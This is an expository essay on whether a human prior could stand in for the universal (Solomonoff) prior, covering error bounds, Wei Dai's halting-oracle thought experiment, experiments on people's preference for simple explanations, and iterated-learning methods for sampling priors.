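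Here *M* is the universal prior, *x*ₜ is the observation at time *t*, and *x*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. 𝔼 is an average over the data that *μ* might produce, and *O*(1) is a constant that does not depend on *μ*. The left side adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities over all time.

For a process with a 100-bit program, the right side is about 69, ignoring the constant. If *M*'s probability for "yes" is wrong by 0.1, so is its probability for "no", and the prediction adds 0.02 to the total. On average, *M* can therefore make an error of this size at most about 3,500 times in an endless sequence, and in the long run its errors shrink towards zero.

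*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. Both conditions matter, because a process that takes a million bits to describe has a limit ten thousand times as high, and a short sequence may end before the errors have shrunk.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a more general version, in which any mixture prior that assigns the true process a weight of *w* has a total error of at most ln(1/*w*). The universal prior gives *μ* a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, and program length affects the bound only through this weight. A prior that gave the true process a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ for some other reason would have a total error of at most about 35.

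This supports Sterkenburg's point that short descriptions are not what makes universal priors work. One could swap the weights of a 10-bit rule and a 30-bit rule, making the prior prefer the longer one. If the shorter rule were true, the swap would raise the bound on the prior's loss by 20 bits. So even if the bounds explain why people do well, they do not show that people have a simplicity prior.

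### What human success is evidence of

The bounds also weaken the inference from human success to a good human prior. If almost any prior does well after enough data, success after a lot of data is little evidence that the prior was good. Someone who receives a thousand yes-or-no corrections could start with a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on the truth and still lose, on average, at most 0.1 bits more per correction than someone who knew the truth from the beginning. Success after three examples is much better evidence, because a learner with a bad prior would not have had enough data to recover. The argument is therefore strongest for abilities such as guessing the meaning of a new word from a few uses, and weaker when it relies on everything humanity knows.

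Humanity learned much of what it knows slowly. Astronomers predict eclipses using centuries of records, telescopes, and mathematics that took generations to develop, rather than inborn expectations. Muhlstein treats evolution, culture and science as one learning system, whose parts inherit beliefs, revise them and pass them on. On this view, a scientist's first guess about a new problem depends heavily on other people's conclusions.

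Endress suggests that people may favour simple theories because those theories are easier to process and so spread more readily. If so, the success of simple theories in the history of science could reflect how ideas spread between people rather than how any one person weighs them. This possibility makes it harder to use that success as evidence for a preference for simplicity.

A society that learns from experience still needs a bias, because it faces the no-free-lunch problem just as an individual does. But culture affects what an engineer would have to copy, because one person's judgments contain only some of what makes science work. A machine with a faithful human prior but no experiments, instruments or critics might do about as well as a person without them.

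Nobody knows how much of people's success comes from their prior and how much from feedback, instruments and culture. An experiment that gives people an unfamiliar task and only a few examples removes most of the help from feedback and instruments, but the participants still bring their language and education with them. This matters less to an engineer than to a psychologist, since a prior that includes useful culture may be more valuable than one without it. But it matters a good deal if the machine has to work in areas where people have not yet built up any knowledge.

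### Whether the human prior meets the condition

The dominance bound requires *P*(*x*) to be at least *wQ*(*x*) for every sequence *x*, and the human prior may not meet this condition for any suitable *Q*. If people give zero probability to even one sequence that has positive probability under *Q*, no positive *w* satisfies the inequality. Some possibilities may never occur to anyone, and it is unclear whether the human prior gives them a tiny probability or none.

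By Putnam's argument, some failures are unavoidable. If a brain is a computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it can never learn to expect, and a predictor with that sequence built in will outperform it by a margin that grows without limit. Such sequences might not matter in practice, but human success so far cannot show whether they do, because it consists of good predictions on the sequences people have met, while the condition covers all sequences. Laboratory experiments have the same limitation, and their sequences are much shorter.

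A person also may not have a single *P* to put into the inequality. Experiments have found that people depart from the Bayesian optimum. If someone's answers change with the wording of a question or the order of the evidence, several sets of probabilities may describe that person equally well.

Despite these doubts, an approximate copy of the human prior could still be good enough for an engineer. The prior does not have to compete with every possible predictor if it gives reasonable weight to the processes the machine will actually encounter and the copy does not lose too much of that weight. But this is an assumption about the machine's future tasks, and it cannot be derived from the mathematics.

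### Approximations that never agree

The fourth step of the argument describes the human prior as an approximation of an ideal one. Neth thinks it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. One could object that an agent might hold the universal prior, which is uncomputable, and use computation only to report it, as someone might use 3.14 while meaning π. Neth replies that this depends on what makes it true that an agent has a particular prior, and doubts that people or machines could have an uncomputable one.

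Having to approximate the universal prior does not make every approximation equally good. Defenders of the prior appeal to convergence when critics object to the choice of reference machine, and to approximations when the objection is that nobody can compute the prior. Neth's dilemma is that these replies conflict, because computable approximations need not converge on one another.

Two very simple priors show how this can happen. The first treats every sequence of 0s and 1s as the result of fair coin tosses. The second gives half its weight to fair coin tosses and half to an endless run of 0s. After ten 0s in a row, the second prior gives the endless run a probability of 1024/1025, or about 99.9%. The first still gives it a probability of zero and puts the chance that the next digit is a 1 at one half, and the disagreement grows with each additional 0.

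Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two becoming polarised, meaning that shared evidence drives them towards the greatest possible disagreement. In the coin example, the second prior initially gives this outcome a probability of one half.

Approximations of the universal prior can differ in the same way, either because they start from different reference machines or because they cut off the search for programs differently on the same machine. If we accepted only approximations that agree on what is impossible, they would all rule out at least one of the same computable sequences, because every computable prior rules out some computable sequence. Neth considers this a substantive assumption about the world, which the universal prior was meant to avoid.

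It is also hard to tell how good an approximation is. Some procedures eventually converge to the universal prior's predictions, but they need not get closer at every step. Someone who stops such a procedure after a week generally cannot know whether its last answer is better than the one it gave on the first day.

Some approximation may still be good enough, but people's success is evidence for the approximation that people have, not for one that an engineer builds independently by shortening the search for programs. This modestly favours borrowing. A copy that keeps some weight on every hypothesis that people take seriously stays within a fixed loss of the original, while two independent approximations of the universal prior may never converge. Neth adds that the dilemma is no new problem for those who already regard a prior as a personal assumption about the world, and a borrowed human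 prior is openly such an assumption.

### The alien halting oracle

If human judgment were an imperfect version of the universal prior, people would be wrong wherever their judgment differed from it. Wei Dai describes a thought experiment in which the two differ, and many readers will think the people are right.

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, a message to an online mailing list, imagines that aliens offer to sell halting oracles, black boxes that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing showed that no program can do this. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can and find nothing wrong. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses the universal prior, in which every hypothesis is a computer program. No program can describe a halting oracle, so the AI gives the aliens' claim zero probability. It attributes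 the sample's correct answers to chance, and further tests cannot change its conclusion.

Dai considered ways to repair the prior. One is to let hypotheses run on a computer with a built-in halting oracle, but the new prior gives zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem for computers with such an oracle. Another is to measure description length in the language of set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, but that prior gives zero probability to a device that can decide whether any given statement of set theory is true. In each case people could apparently come to believe in something the prior excludes.

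The first people to reply pointed out that a finite test cannot identify a true oracle. Moshe Looks, a colleague of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, proposed that the AI could give positive probability to a box that handles all programs up to some size *S*. Dai answered that this probability would be only about 2⁻ˢ, with *S* measured in bits, because the box would have to contain about *S* bits of information that no shorter program can generate. A person's probability would level off at some positive value as *S* grew. If that value were one in a million, or about 2⁻²⁰, the AI would be more sceptical than the person for every size above 20 bits. Even after tests had confirmed that the box worked up to size *S*, the AI would give a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ that it worked on programs 100 bits longer.

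Goertzel (2005) argued that a finite mind has no evidence that can distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have", so a correct theory should give the two the same probability. He accepted Dai's contrast between the AI and a person, but blamed the paradox on the attempt to define induction by program length. He thought a theory based on a mind's actual experience could avoid it.

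The programmer Hal Finney at first sided with the AI. Finney reasoned that if one accepts the universal prior, the aliens must be cheating, and a world with real oracles is no more worth considering than a world with true contradictions. Finney (2005) later asked how anyone could test the box. People can check its answers only on problems they have already solved or whose solutions are easy to verify, and a very fast ordinary computer might pass both kinds of test. Dai suggested starting from a known solution and building a hard problem around it, but Finney worried that such problems might be easier than the general case. Finney also said that if the box solved every problem anyone gave it, it would probably be worth the money even if it was not a true oracle.

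The dominance bound supports that practical attitude. Sterkenburg explains that one can defend the universal prior without assuming that nature is computable, so long as our methods of prediction are. Suppose people use the box by a computable method, such as trusting its answers and checking them whenever someone finds out whether a program stopped. That method corresponds to some program, so the universal prior's total loss can exceed theirs by at most a fixed number of bits. On predictions that someone later checks, the AI would learn to rely on the box about as well as people do, even though it gives zero probability to the box being an oracle.

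In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai later asked whether an AI that approximated the universal prior might do as well as any other agent "even though it wouldn't have what we'd consider correct beliefs". Given the bound, the answer is partly yes for the universal prior itself, at least for prediction, but the full guarantee does not extend to any approximation that a computer can run.

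Dai also argued that every precise theory of induction would have a similar gap. For any prior, there is a smallest whole number to which it gives less than some absurdly small probability. This description is short, so by the spirit of Occam's razor the number deserves a higher probability than the prior gives it. A commenter objected that the universal prior counts only descriptions from which a computer can produce the number, and this is not one of them. Dai replied that this restriction itself seemed wrong, since uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device that finds the number.

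The oracle case casts doubt on the idea that the human prior is just an approximation of the universal prior, because people seem willing to entertain hypotheses that the universal prior excludes. It does not show that people are right and the universal prior is wrong. If the brain is computable, people's judgments about oracles are computable too, so a machine could in principle copy them without being able to compute what an oracle computes.

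### From a working example to a usable prior

The argument shows that a physical system can carry a bias good enough for the problems that people solve, under the conditions in which they solve them. But this workable approximation is in people's heads, and the argument gives no method for extracting it. An engineer would have to keep enough weight on the hypotheses that matter without a list of them and without being able to measure *w* directly. A good prior could exist, and every practical attempt to copy it could still lose something essential.

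The human prior also need not be a simplicity prior, since none of the five steps involves description length. If an engineer replaced it with a formula for simplicity, human success might no longer be evidence that the prior is good enough.

The argument is least certain outside human domains. The evolutionary explanation and the record of success both concern problems that people or their ancestors faced, and on new kinds of problems the human bias toward simple hypotheses could do worse than a much weaker one. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that building human ideas about thinking into machines does not work in the long run. In image recognition, networks with only a few built-in assumptions overtook systems that relied on hand-designed features, and methods with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced those networks.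 The dominance bound suggests that this happens partly because a good prior saves a fixed number of bits, which matters less as data become plentiful.

But Sutton's examples concern people's theories about how they think, which may differ greatly from the prior their brains use. To find out what that prior favours, researchers have to observe which explanation people choose when several fit the same data.

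## What experiments show about the human preference for simplicity

Experiments have repeatedly found that people prefer simple explanations, but that preference could come from a simplicity prior, from the Occam factor, or from simple ideas being easier to think of and remember. An engineer would have to copy something different in each case.

### Short rules and single causes

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied categories that depend on three yes-or-no features and contain four of the eight possible objects. Every such category has one of six logical forms, and people find some forms much harder to learn than others. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, found that the order of difficulty matches the length of the shortest formula for each form, where length is the number of times features appear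 in the formula. "Large" has length 1, while "large and dark, or not large and not dark" has length 4. People find the form of length 1 easiest, then the form of length 4, then the three forms of length 6, which are about equally hard, and finally the form of length 10.

Feldman then tested 41 forms with three or four features, using pictures of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. A screen showed every possible amoeba, sorted into examples and non-examples, for 10 to 20 seconds. Participants then classified the amoebas one at a time. They did worse as the formulas got longer, and better when there were fewer examples than non-examples. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance. The second factor may also explain why people learn "A and B" more easily than "A or B", although both have length 2. Only one of the four possible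 combinations satisfies "A and B", while three satisfy "A or B".

Participants had already seen every amoeba with its label, so the test measured how well they had understood and remembered a category, not what they expected of new cases. The result could come from a simplicity prior, or from short rules being easier to remember than long ones.

The lengths also depend on Feldman's language, which has only "and", "or" and "not". The hardest of the six forms accepts objects that have an even number of the three features, counting zero as even. If the language had a symbol for "one or the other but not both", that rule would mention each feature only once, and no rule that uses all three could be shorter. People find the rule difficult, which suggests that they either lack such a symbol or can't use it easily.

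In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked participants to imagine being a doctor on the planet Zorg, where an alien has two symptoms. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. That choice doesn't require a bias toward simplicity, because if all three diseases are equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one disease than two.

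In a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 people how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 had one of the other two diseases and 620 had the other. If the diseases strike independently, about 504 aliens have both of the common ones, so the pair is about ten times as likely as the single disease. More than a third of participants still chose the single disease.

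Across eight versions with different frequencies, the percentages matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who took full account of the frequencies but started with odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the single cause (a prior of 79%, or about two bits). Each participant answered only once, so this prior describes the group, and perhaps no individual held it.

People gave up the preference for simplicity when the probabilities were clear. Lombrozo describes a 1994 experiment in which David Lagnado gave 20 computer science students the probability of having both diseases. Each student saw several versions of the problem, and none preferred the single disease when it was less likely. In Lombrozo's final experiment, unambiguous probabilities could also overcome the preference. The prior seems to matter most when people do not have the relevant probability or do not work it out, which is the usual situation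 outside a laboratory.

The number of causes is not always the right measure of simplicity. Endress discusses a 2017 study by Pacer and Lombrozo in which a patient has lost weight and feels tired. One explanation is that the patient has a reduced appetite and insomnia. Another is that depression caused the reduced appetite and the insomnia. The second explanation has three causes and the first has two, but people preferred the second, which leaves only one cause, depression, unexplained.

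The strength of the preference depends on causal structure, and it can even reverse. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* (2019), 544 adults compared simple and complex explanations. They favoured one cause over two most strongly when they had two separate effects to explain. The preference was modest when two causes jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under another causal structure. Johnson, Valenti and Keil, in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (2019), attribute such shifts to opposing rules of thumb, some favouring simple explanations and others complex ones. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may favour a single disease because they assume that diseases are rare. In that case, Lombrozo's 4 to 1 figure would partly reflect knowledge about illness, and an engineer could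 not safely apply it to other subjects.

### A penalty for flexible explanations

Other experiments have fixed the prior odds at 1 to 1 and still found a preference for the simpler hypothesis, as the Occam factor would predict. Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols (2018), in *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People*, show that this factor can outweigh a better fit. Their example is a coin that lands heads 4 times in 10. A fair coin does this with probability 0.21. Under a rival hypothesis, the chance of heads is one of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, all equally likely. Its best setting, 0.4, fits better than the fair coin, with a probability of 0.25, but most of its other settings fit badly, and the average over all eight is 0.11. At equal prior odds, the fair-coin hypothesis is therefore almost twice as probable as its rival.

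To see whether people reason this way, Blanchard and colleagues described two equally common species of frog-like animals, velmos and zorgits, whose young inherit their mother's number of red spots. A quarter of velmos have two spots. Some participants learned that zorgits always have two spots, others that they have anywhere from 1 to 4, and others that they have anywhere from 1 to 100. All 178 participants then judged which species a mother and her two babies, each with two spots, belonged to.

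The probability of such a family is 25% for velmos and 100%, 25% or 1% for zorgits, depending on the version. On a scale from 1 (strongly favouring velmos) to 6 (strongly favouring zorgits), the average answers were 4.62, 3.95 and 2.55, respectively. People favoured zorgits less as that hypothesis became more flexible, although they knew the species were equally common. Only 6% mentioned anything like flexibility when they explained their choice.

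Endress suggests another explanation, that participants rejected the flexible hypothesis because it was awkward to think about. It is hard to picture a hundred equally likely numbers of spots, and people tend to distrust what they find hard to process. For example, they judge hard-to-read text as less true.

A second experiment by Blanchard and colleagues used bowls of sweets, with probabilities too difficult for participants to calculate. Participants again penalised the flexible hypothesis, even when one of its settings fitted the data perfectly. This makes it unlikely that they were just doing the arithmetic, but it does not answer Endress's objection, because the flexible hypothesis was still harder to describe. Verbal difficulty matters less in a task where people can see both hypotheses on a screen.

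### Ten dots and two shapes

*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (2026), a preprint published by the journal eLife, describes a task in which participants saw ten dots and two shapes on each trial, with one shape in the upper half of the screen and the other in the lower half. A computer had picked one of the shapes at random, then a random location on it, and scattered the dots around that location. Participants had to say which shape the dots came from. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds.

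Each shape is a family of hypotheses, with one hypothesis for every location on it. Someone who looks only for the best fit chooses the shape nearest to the average position of the dots. An ideal Bayesian observer instead averages the likelihood over all the locations on each shape.

For example, suppose one shape is a point and the other is a line one unit long, whose middle is one unit directly above the point. The dots scatter with a standard deviation of one unit, and their average position is halfway between the point and the middle of the line. The middle of the line then fits the dots exactly as well as the point does, but the fit gets worse towards the ends, where the likelihood is 29% of its value at the middle. The average likelihood over the whole line is about 70% of the value at the middle, so the ideal observer gives the point a probability of about 59%.

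The researchers used an approximation that splits the effect of averaging into four penalties:

$$\ln P(X \mid M) \approx \ln P(X \mid \hat\vartheta) - (\text{dimensionality} + \text{boundary} + \text{volume} + \text{robustness}).$$

Here *X* is the set of dots, *M* is the shape, and ϑ̂ is the location on the shape that fits best.

- **Dimensionality** counts the adjustable numbers. A line has one, the position along it, and a point has none.
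- **Boundary** applies when the best location is at the end of a line. Such a location has neighbours on only one side, so fewer locations fit well.
- **Volume** is the length of the line. A longer line is a more flexible hypothesis.
- **Robustness** depends on curvature. If a curve bends around the dots, many of its locations are almost equally close to them. If it bends away, the fit worsens quickly on either side of the best location.

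The researchers divided 202 people into four groups of about 50, and each group worked with a pair of shapes chosen to bring out one penalty. They then estimated people's sensitivity to each penalty, which is how strongly it affected their choices relative to how strongly fit did. A sensitivity of 0 means people ignored the penalty, and 1 is the Bayesian optimum.

A second experiment showed 201 new participants the same shapes and dots but asked them only to pick the shape closer to the centre of the cloud. The correct answer now depended on distance alone, so the best sensitivity to every penalty was 0.

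| Penalty | Shape it counts against | Sensitivity when finding the source | Sensitivity when picking the nearer shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | A line, against a point | 4.66 ± 0.96 | 2.29 ± 0.41 |
| Boundary | A line with its end towards the dots, against one with its side towards them | 1.12 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| Volume | A longer line, against a shorter one | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |
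| Robustness | A curve bending away from the dots, against one bending around them | 2.21 ± 0.12 | 2.27 ± 0.15 |

Participants had little chance to learn these preferences during the task. They did 500 trials each and, after a short training session, saw their score only once every 100 trials. Even perfect use of the penalties would have gained them only about five extra correct answers.

The researchers also trained neural networks on both versions. Networks that learned to find the source developed sensitivities close to the ideal, while those that learned to pick the nearer shape showed almost none. People showed much the same preferences under both sets of instructions, even though in the second version those preferences could only lower their accuracy.

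Careless choices or imprecise perception would not explain the preference for simplicity. In simulations, random errors in choosing did not shift the dividing line between the shapes, and a blurred view of the dots shifted it in favour of the more flexible shape. The researchers suggest that people are unsure which location on a shape is nearest and automatically average over the possibilities.

### What the reviewers questioned

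eLife published the preprint with three reviews and a provisional reply, before any revision. One reviewer pointed out that four pairs of shapes are a narrow basis for a general claim. The researchers replied that the boundary and robustness penalties vary with the position of the dots, so the experiment covered many values of each. They agreed that more shapes, and different numbers of dots, would be worth testing.

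The same reviewer doubted that sensitivity to a penalty shows a preference for simpler shapes, and could not see how boundary and robustness related to simplicity. The researchers answered the first doubt with the raw choices, which showed that people tended to choose the simpler shape when both were equally far from the dots. The second doubt is partly about terminology. Few people would call a curve simpler because it bends towards the data, but the penalty comes from the same averaging as the others.

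Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate such penalties on the spot. The researchers had suggested that people give most weight to whatever is easiest to work out, since counting adjustable numbers is easy and measuring the volume of a whole family of possibilities is usually hard. But they concede in their reply that volume may not be hard to compute in this task, because it depends only on the length of the line. People can see at a glance which line is longer, so their low sensitivity to volume still needs an explanation.

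### Why a table of prior probabilities would not be enough

The four penalties are parts of the Occam factor, so they apply even when the hypotheses are equally probable beforehand. An engineer who copied only people's prior probabilities would miss whatever part of their preference comes from how they average each hypothesis's fit over its parameter values.

The boundary and robustness penalties provide the clearest evidence, because they change with the position of the dots and a fixed preference for one shape over the other could not reproduce them.

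The result for dimensionality is harder to interpret, because its penalty was the same on every trial. With ten dots, one adjustable number adds a penalty of ½ ln(10/2π), or about 0.23, which favours the point by a factor of 1.26 when both shapes fit equally well. A sensitivity of 4.66 raises that factor to about 3. The experiment cannot show whether people exaggerated the penalty or averaged correctly and also started with a prior of about 2 to 1 in favour of the point. A simplicity prior could not explain the result for volume, however, because a sensitivity below 1 would imply a prior in favour of the longer line.

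This ambiguity could lead an engineer to count the same preference twice. If people favoured the point by 3 to 1, the engineer might record those odds as the human prior. A machine that used this prior and also averaged correctly would multiply the odds by its own factor of 1.26 and favour the point by almost 4 to 1. To avoid this, the engineer needs a model of how people reason as well as a record of what they choose.

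Copying the way people average may not be desirable either. In the version where people had to find the source, those whose sensitivity was furthest from 1 tended to be less accurate, especially on dimensionality and robustness. A machine that can average exactly would do better to keep its own method and borrow only the prior. If the problem is too large for exact averaging, the human shortcut might be useful.

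### Simpler than the mazes warranted

*Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality* (Rubino, Dayan and Wu, 2026) tested whether people expect simple patterns even when nothing rewards them for it. Participants had to discover a hidden 32-step path through a maze by choosing left, right or up. A correct choice moved them forward, and a wrong one took away a life and part of their bonus.

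In the first two experiments, the researchers built each path from two pieces, A and B. Each piece had four steps, such as left, left, up, up. They arranged the pieces in a pattern eight pieces long, such as ABABABAB. The patterns ranged from simple to complex, so expecting a simple one brought no advantage.

The researchers compared several measures of simplicity, including the length of the shortest expression that describes a path. The best predictor of accuracy was a cruder measure called fragment simplicity, which counts the repetitions and mirror images in all stretches of a sequence. For example, adding an A to AABAB gives a score of 7, while adding a B gives 6. The score can be calculated without searching for the shortest description.

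In the first experiment, 66 people knew that the paths consisted of repeated pieces. When their next move revealed which piece they expected, they favoured the one that made the pattern simpler. A difference of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of choosing that piece by 1.67. A limit of 20 seconds per maze reduced accuracy from 74% to 69% but did not weaken this preference. The 59 people in the second experiment knew nothing about the pieces but showed a similar preference, with a factor of 1.55.

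In the third experiment, the researchers removed the pieces and generated paths at random, matching only how often each step occurred and how often it followed each other step. The 60 participants still favoured moves that made the path simpler, even after the analysis allowed for a tendency to repeat the last move. They chose correctly 58% of the time, worse than a simulation that used only the true frequencies of the steps. But participants with a stronger preference for simplicity did no worse than the rest, so the preference does not explain the low accuracy.

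This looks more like a prior than the results with the dots do, because people expected simple paths before they had evidence for them. The preference also responded to experience in some ways, weakening as people worked through each maze and being stronger in those whose first mazes happened to be simple. But it grew slightly over the 20 mazes, whereas someone who updated by Bayes' rule should have come to expect irregular paths after many irregular mazes.

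Rubino and colleagues think that people build hypotheses by reusing fragments of earlier ones, which saves them from searching through every possible pattern. In all three experiments, people with a stronger preference for simplicity tended to respond faster when a simpler option was available. However, the data cannot show whether the preference affects which hypotheses people think of, which of those they choose, or both.

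If simple patterns come to mind first, asking people to rate a ready-made list of hypotheses would hide much of their bias toward simplicity, because they would not have to think of the hypotheses themselves. A better way to measure the human prior in order to copy it would also record which hypotheses people propose unprompted.

### Whether formal simplicity predicts what people find easy

Endress supports his wider case against formal complexity with examples from perception and learning. For example, people notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than they notice that it consists of two identical copies side by side. Yet producing the symmetrical figure takes an extra step, because the shape has to be reversed as well as copied and moved.

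The same rule can also be easy to learn in one setting and hard in another. Seven-month-old babies who have heard "ledidi" and "wijeje" can recognise the same pattern in "bapopo". Adults learn such repetition patterns in vowels but not in consonants, although rats learn both equally well. Adults also fail when the pattern consists of parts of speech, such as noun, noun, verb. Animals readily connect a taste with later sickness and a sound with pain, but they find it hard or impossible to connect a taste with pain. The rules in each comparison have the same form, so their length cannot explain the difference.

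The idea that learners minimise description length can also lead to strange predictions if taken literally. Endress considers a child who hears "dog" repeated many times and then "pig" repeated equally often. A learner that stored what it heard as compactly as possible would treat "dogdogdog" as a word after one minute, "dogdogdogdog" after two minutes and "dogdogdogdogdog" after three.

He also offers a different reason for the preference Lombrozo found. A single disease ties two symptoms together and makes them easier to remember, just as babies can keep track of more objects when someone names them. People may then prefer the single cause because it is easier to handle. This could also explain why participants in another of Lombrozo's experiments, after choosing a simple but unlikely explanation, overestimated how common its disease was. The reason for the preference matters when copying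 it as a prior if the machine will face problems that strain human memory but not its own.

Defenders of simplicity can reply that Endress's examples count only against particular measures of it. A measure that suits people has to use the building blocks of their thoughts, a set that psychologists call a language of thought. If "mirror image" is one of those blocks, a symmetrical figure has a short description. Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that most of their theory's specific predictions depend on how the mind represents things and whether it finds the simplest description. Endress himself says that a workable measure should start from the operations learners actually have.

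Some researchers have tried to identify those operations from behaviour. *Quantification and the language of thought* (2009) describes a concept-learning experiment in the style of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Its results suggest people find it easier to think in terms of "all the objects" or "some of the objects" than "all the features". In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) note that theorists usually assume the building blocks in advance, and look for an empirical basis for choosing them.

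The reply is useful only if evidence could prove it wrong. Any prior favours short descriptions in some language, so a theorist who can add a building block whenever people find something easy can explain any result. A proper test would estimate the building blocks from one set of tasks and use them to predict what people find easy in another. Endress's examples suggest that this will be difficult, because the building blocks for vowels seem to differ from those for consonants.

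In one respect, though, his examples favour borrowing learners' biases over using a formula for simplicity. Food causes sickness far more often than sounds do, so an animal that more readily learns to connect food with sickness has a useful bias. A prior based only on the length of the rule would treat both connections alike. To capture such a bias, an engineer would have to measure what learners expect in each domain, even where no known definition of simplicity predicts it.

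## Drawing samples from people's priors

When people judge hypotheses after seeing data, their answers combine their prior with their reading of the data, and the experiment with dots and shapes could not fully separate the two. Another approach is to collect samples from the prior, which doesn't require anyone to state a probability. A sample is one hypothesis drawn with the probability that a person's prior gives it, so if someone's prior for a simple rule is 0.8, about 800 of 1,000 samples will be that rule. The difficulty is designing a task in which people's answers are such samples.

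### Learning from the previous learner

One such task is iterated learning, which the linguist Simon Kirby introduced in 2001 as a model of how languages pass between generations. The first person sees some data, infers a rule and uses it to produce new data. The second person learns only from those new data and produces more for the third, and so on down the chain. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007), Griffiths and Kalish proved that under certain conditions the chain ends up sampling from the learners' prior, whatever data the first person saw.

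The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior and apply Bayes' rule with the correct likelihoods. It also assumes that each learner samples a rule from the posterior instead of always choosing the most probable one.

Suppose that at some point in the chain every rule *h* occurs with its prior probability *P(h)*. The next person then sees data *d* with probability *P(d)*, the sum of *P(d | h)P(h)* over all rules. That person picks a particular rule *h′* with probability

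$$\sum_d P(h' \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h')\,P(h') = P(h').$$

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one rule add up to 1. So once the rules are distributed according to the prior, they stay that way. If every rule can eventually lead to every other, their distribution approaches the prior from any starting point. The first data directly affect only one step of the chain, while the prior affects every step.

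For example, suppose there are two rules, a simple one with a prior of 0.8 and a complex one with a prior of 0.2. Each person passes on a single datum, either 0 or 1. A 1 has probability 0.3 under the simple rule and 0.7 under the complex one. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{simple} \mid 1) = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.632, \qquad P(\text{simple} \mid 0) = \frac{0.56}{0.62} \approx 0.903.$$

Someone who holds the simple rule produces a 1 three times in ten, so the next person picks the simple rule with probability 0.3 × 0.632 + 0.7 × 0.903 ≈ 0.822. If the previous person holds the complex rule, that probability is 0.7 × 0.632 + 0.3 × 0.903 ≈ 0.713. The long-run share *s* of the simple rule therefore satisfies *s* = 0.822*s* + 0.713(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.8, which equals the prior. If the first person holds the complex rule, the probability of the simple rule is 0.713 for the second person,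 0.791 for the third and 0.799 for the fourth.

The chain settles more slowly when each person passes on more data. With ten data points per person instead of one, the next person can usually tell which rule produced them, so the rule changes less often. The chain still settles at 0.8, but it takes 12 steps instead of 2 to get within 0.01 of it. If the two rules could never produce the same data, the chain would keep its first rule forever.

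In principle, such a chain could resolve the ambiguity in the experiment with dots and shapes. The Occam factor is part of how a learner weighs data, which cancels out in the proof and leaves the prior odds between the two shapes. However, it cancels only if people weigh the data correctly. If they penalize an adjustable parameter too heavily, the chain will contain too many points and too few lines, and this error will look like part of the prior.

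The learners can also have different priors, so the chain need not settle on any one person's. One solution is to build the whole chain from a single person. *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, by Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, describes a method in which a person's answers on one trial can determine what the same person sees on the next.

### If people always choose the likelier rule

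In the example above, the simple rule has the higher posterior after either datum. People who always choose the likelier rule will therefore choose the simple one every time. The simple rule will then make up 100% of the chain from the second person on, which overstates its prior probability of 0.8.

The same thing happens with any prior above 0.7, so a researcher could not tell a prior of 0.71 from one of 0.99. If the prior is between 0.3 and 0.7, each person picks whichever rule better fits the datum, and the chain settles at 50% for every prior in that range. Griffiths and Kalish found a similar pattern in an example with two languages. When learners always chose the likelier language, many different priors led to the same outcome, which depended on how much the languages overlapped and how often speakers made errors. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman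 and Griffiths, 2007) also shows that transmission can magnify weak biases, so a language feature that nearly everyone shares may come from only a slight preference in each learner.

Whether chains reveal the prior depends on how people choose. Griffiths and Kalish defend their assumption by citing probability matching, a common finding in which people choose each option about as often as it is correct. But people don't always do this, and someone trying hard to be right has a reason to pick the most likely answer.

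### Chains that drifted to straight lines

In 2007 the psychologists Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the idea on 288 students. Each student saw a horizontal bar and had to guess the height of a matching vertical bar. In 50 training trials, the computer showed the correct height after each guess. In 50 test trials it gave no feedback, and half of the bars had new widths. The student's test answers then became the next student's training examples, though the students didn't know this.

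The students formed 32 chains of nine. In eight chains, the first student trained on heights that rose with width in a straight line. In the other chains, the first student saw a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs, with eight chains for each. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line, including 20 of the 24 that had started with something else. Three had settled on a falling line, and one had not settled.

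This is good evidence that people strongly expect rising lines, as earlier experiments on learning had suggested. It does not show that the prior for a rising line is 28/32, or 87.5%. A quarter of the chains began with a rising line, nine steps may have been too few for other chains to converge on the prior, and students who favoured the most likely answer would have exaggerated the prior. The researchers wrote that they would need significantly more data to map the whole distribution.

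Description length also accounts for only part of the result. A preference for short formulas could explain why the U-shapes and random pairs disappeared, but it doesn't easily explain why most of the chains that began with a falling line ended with a rising one, because the formula for a falling line is only slightly longer. People may expect more of one thing to go with more of another because they have often seen it happen.

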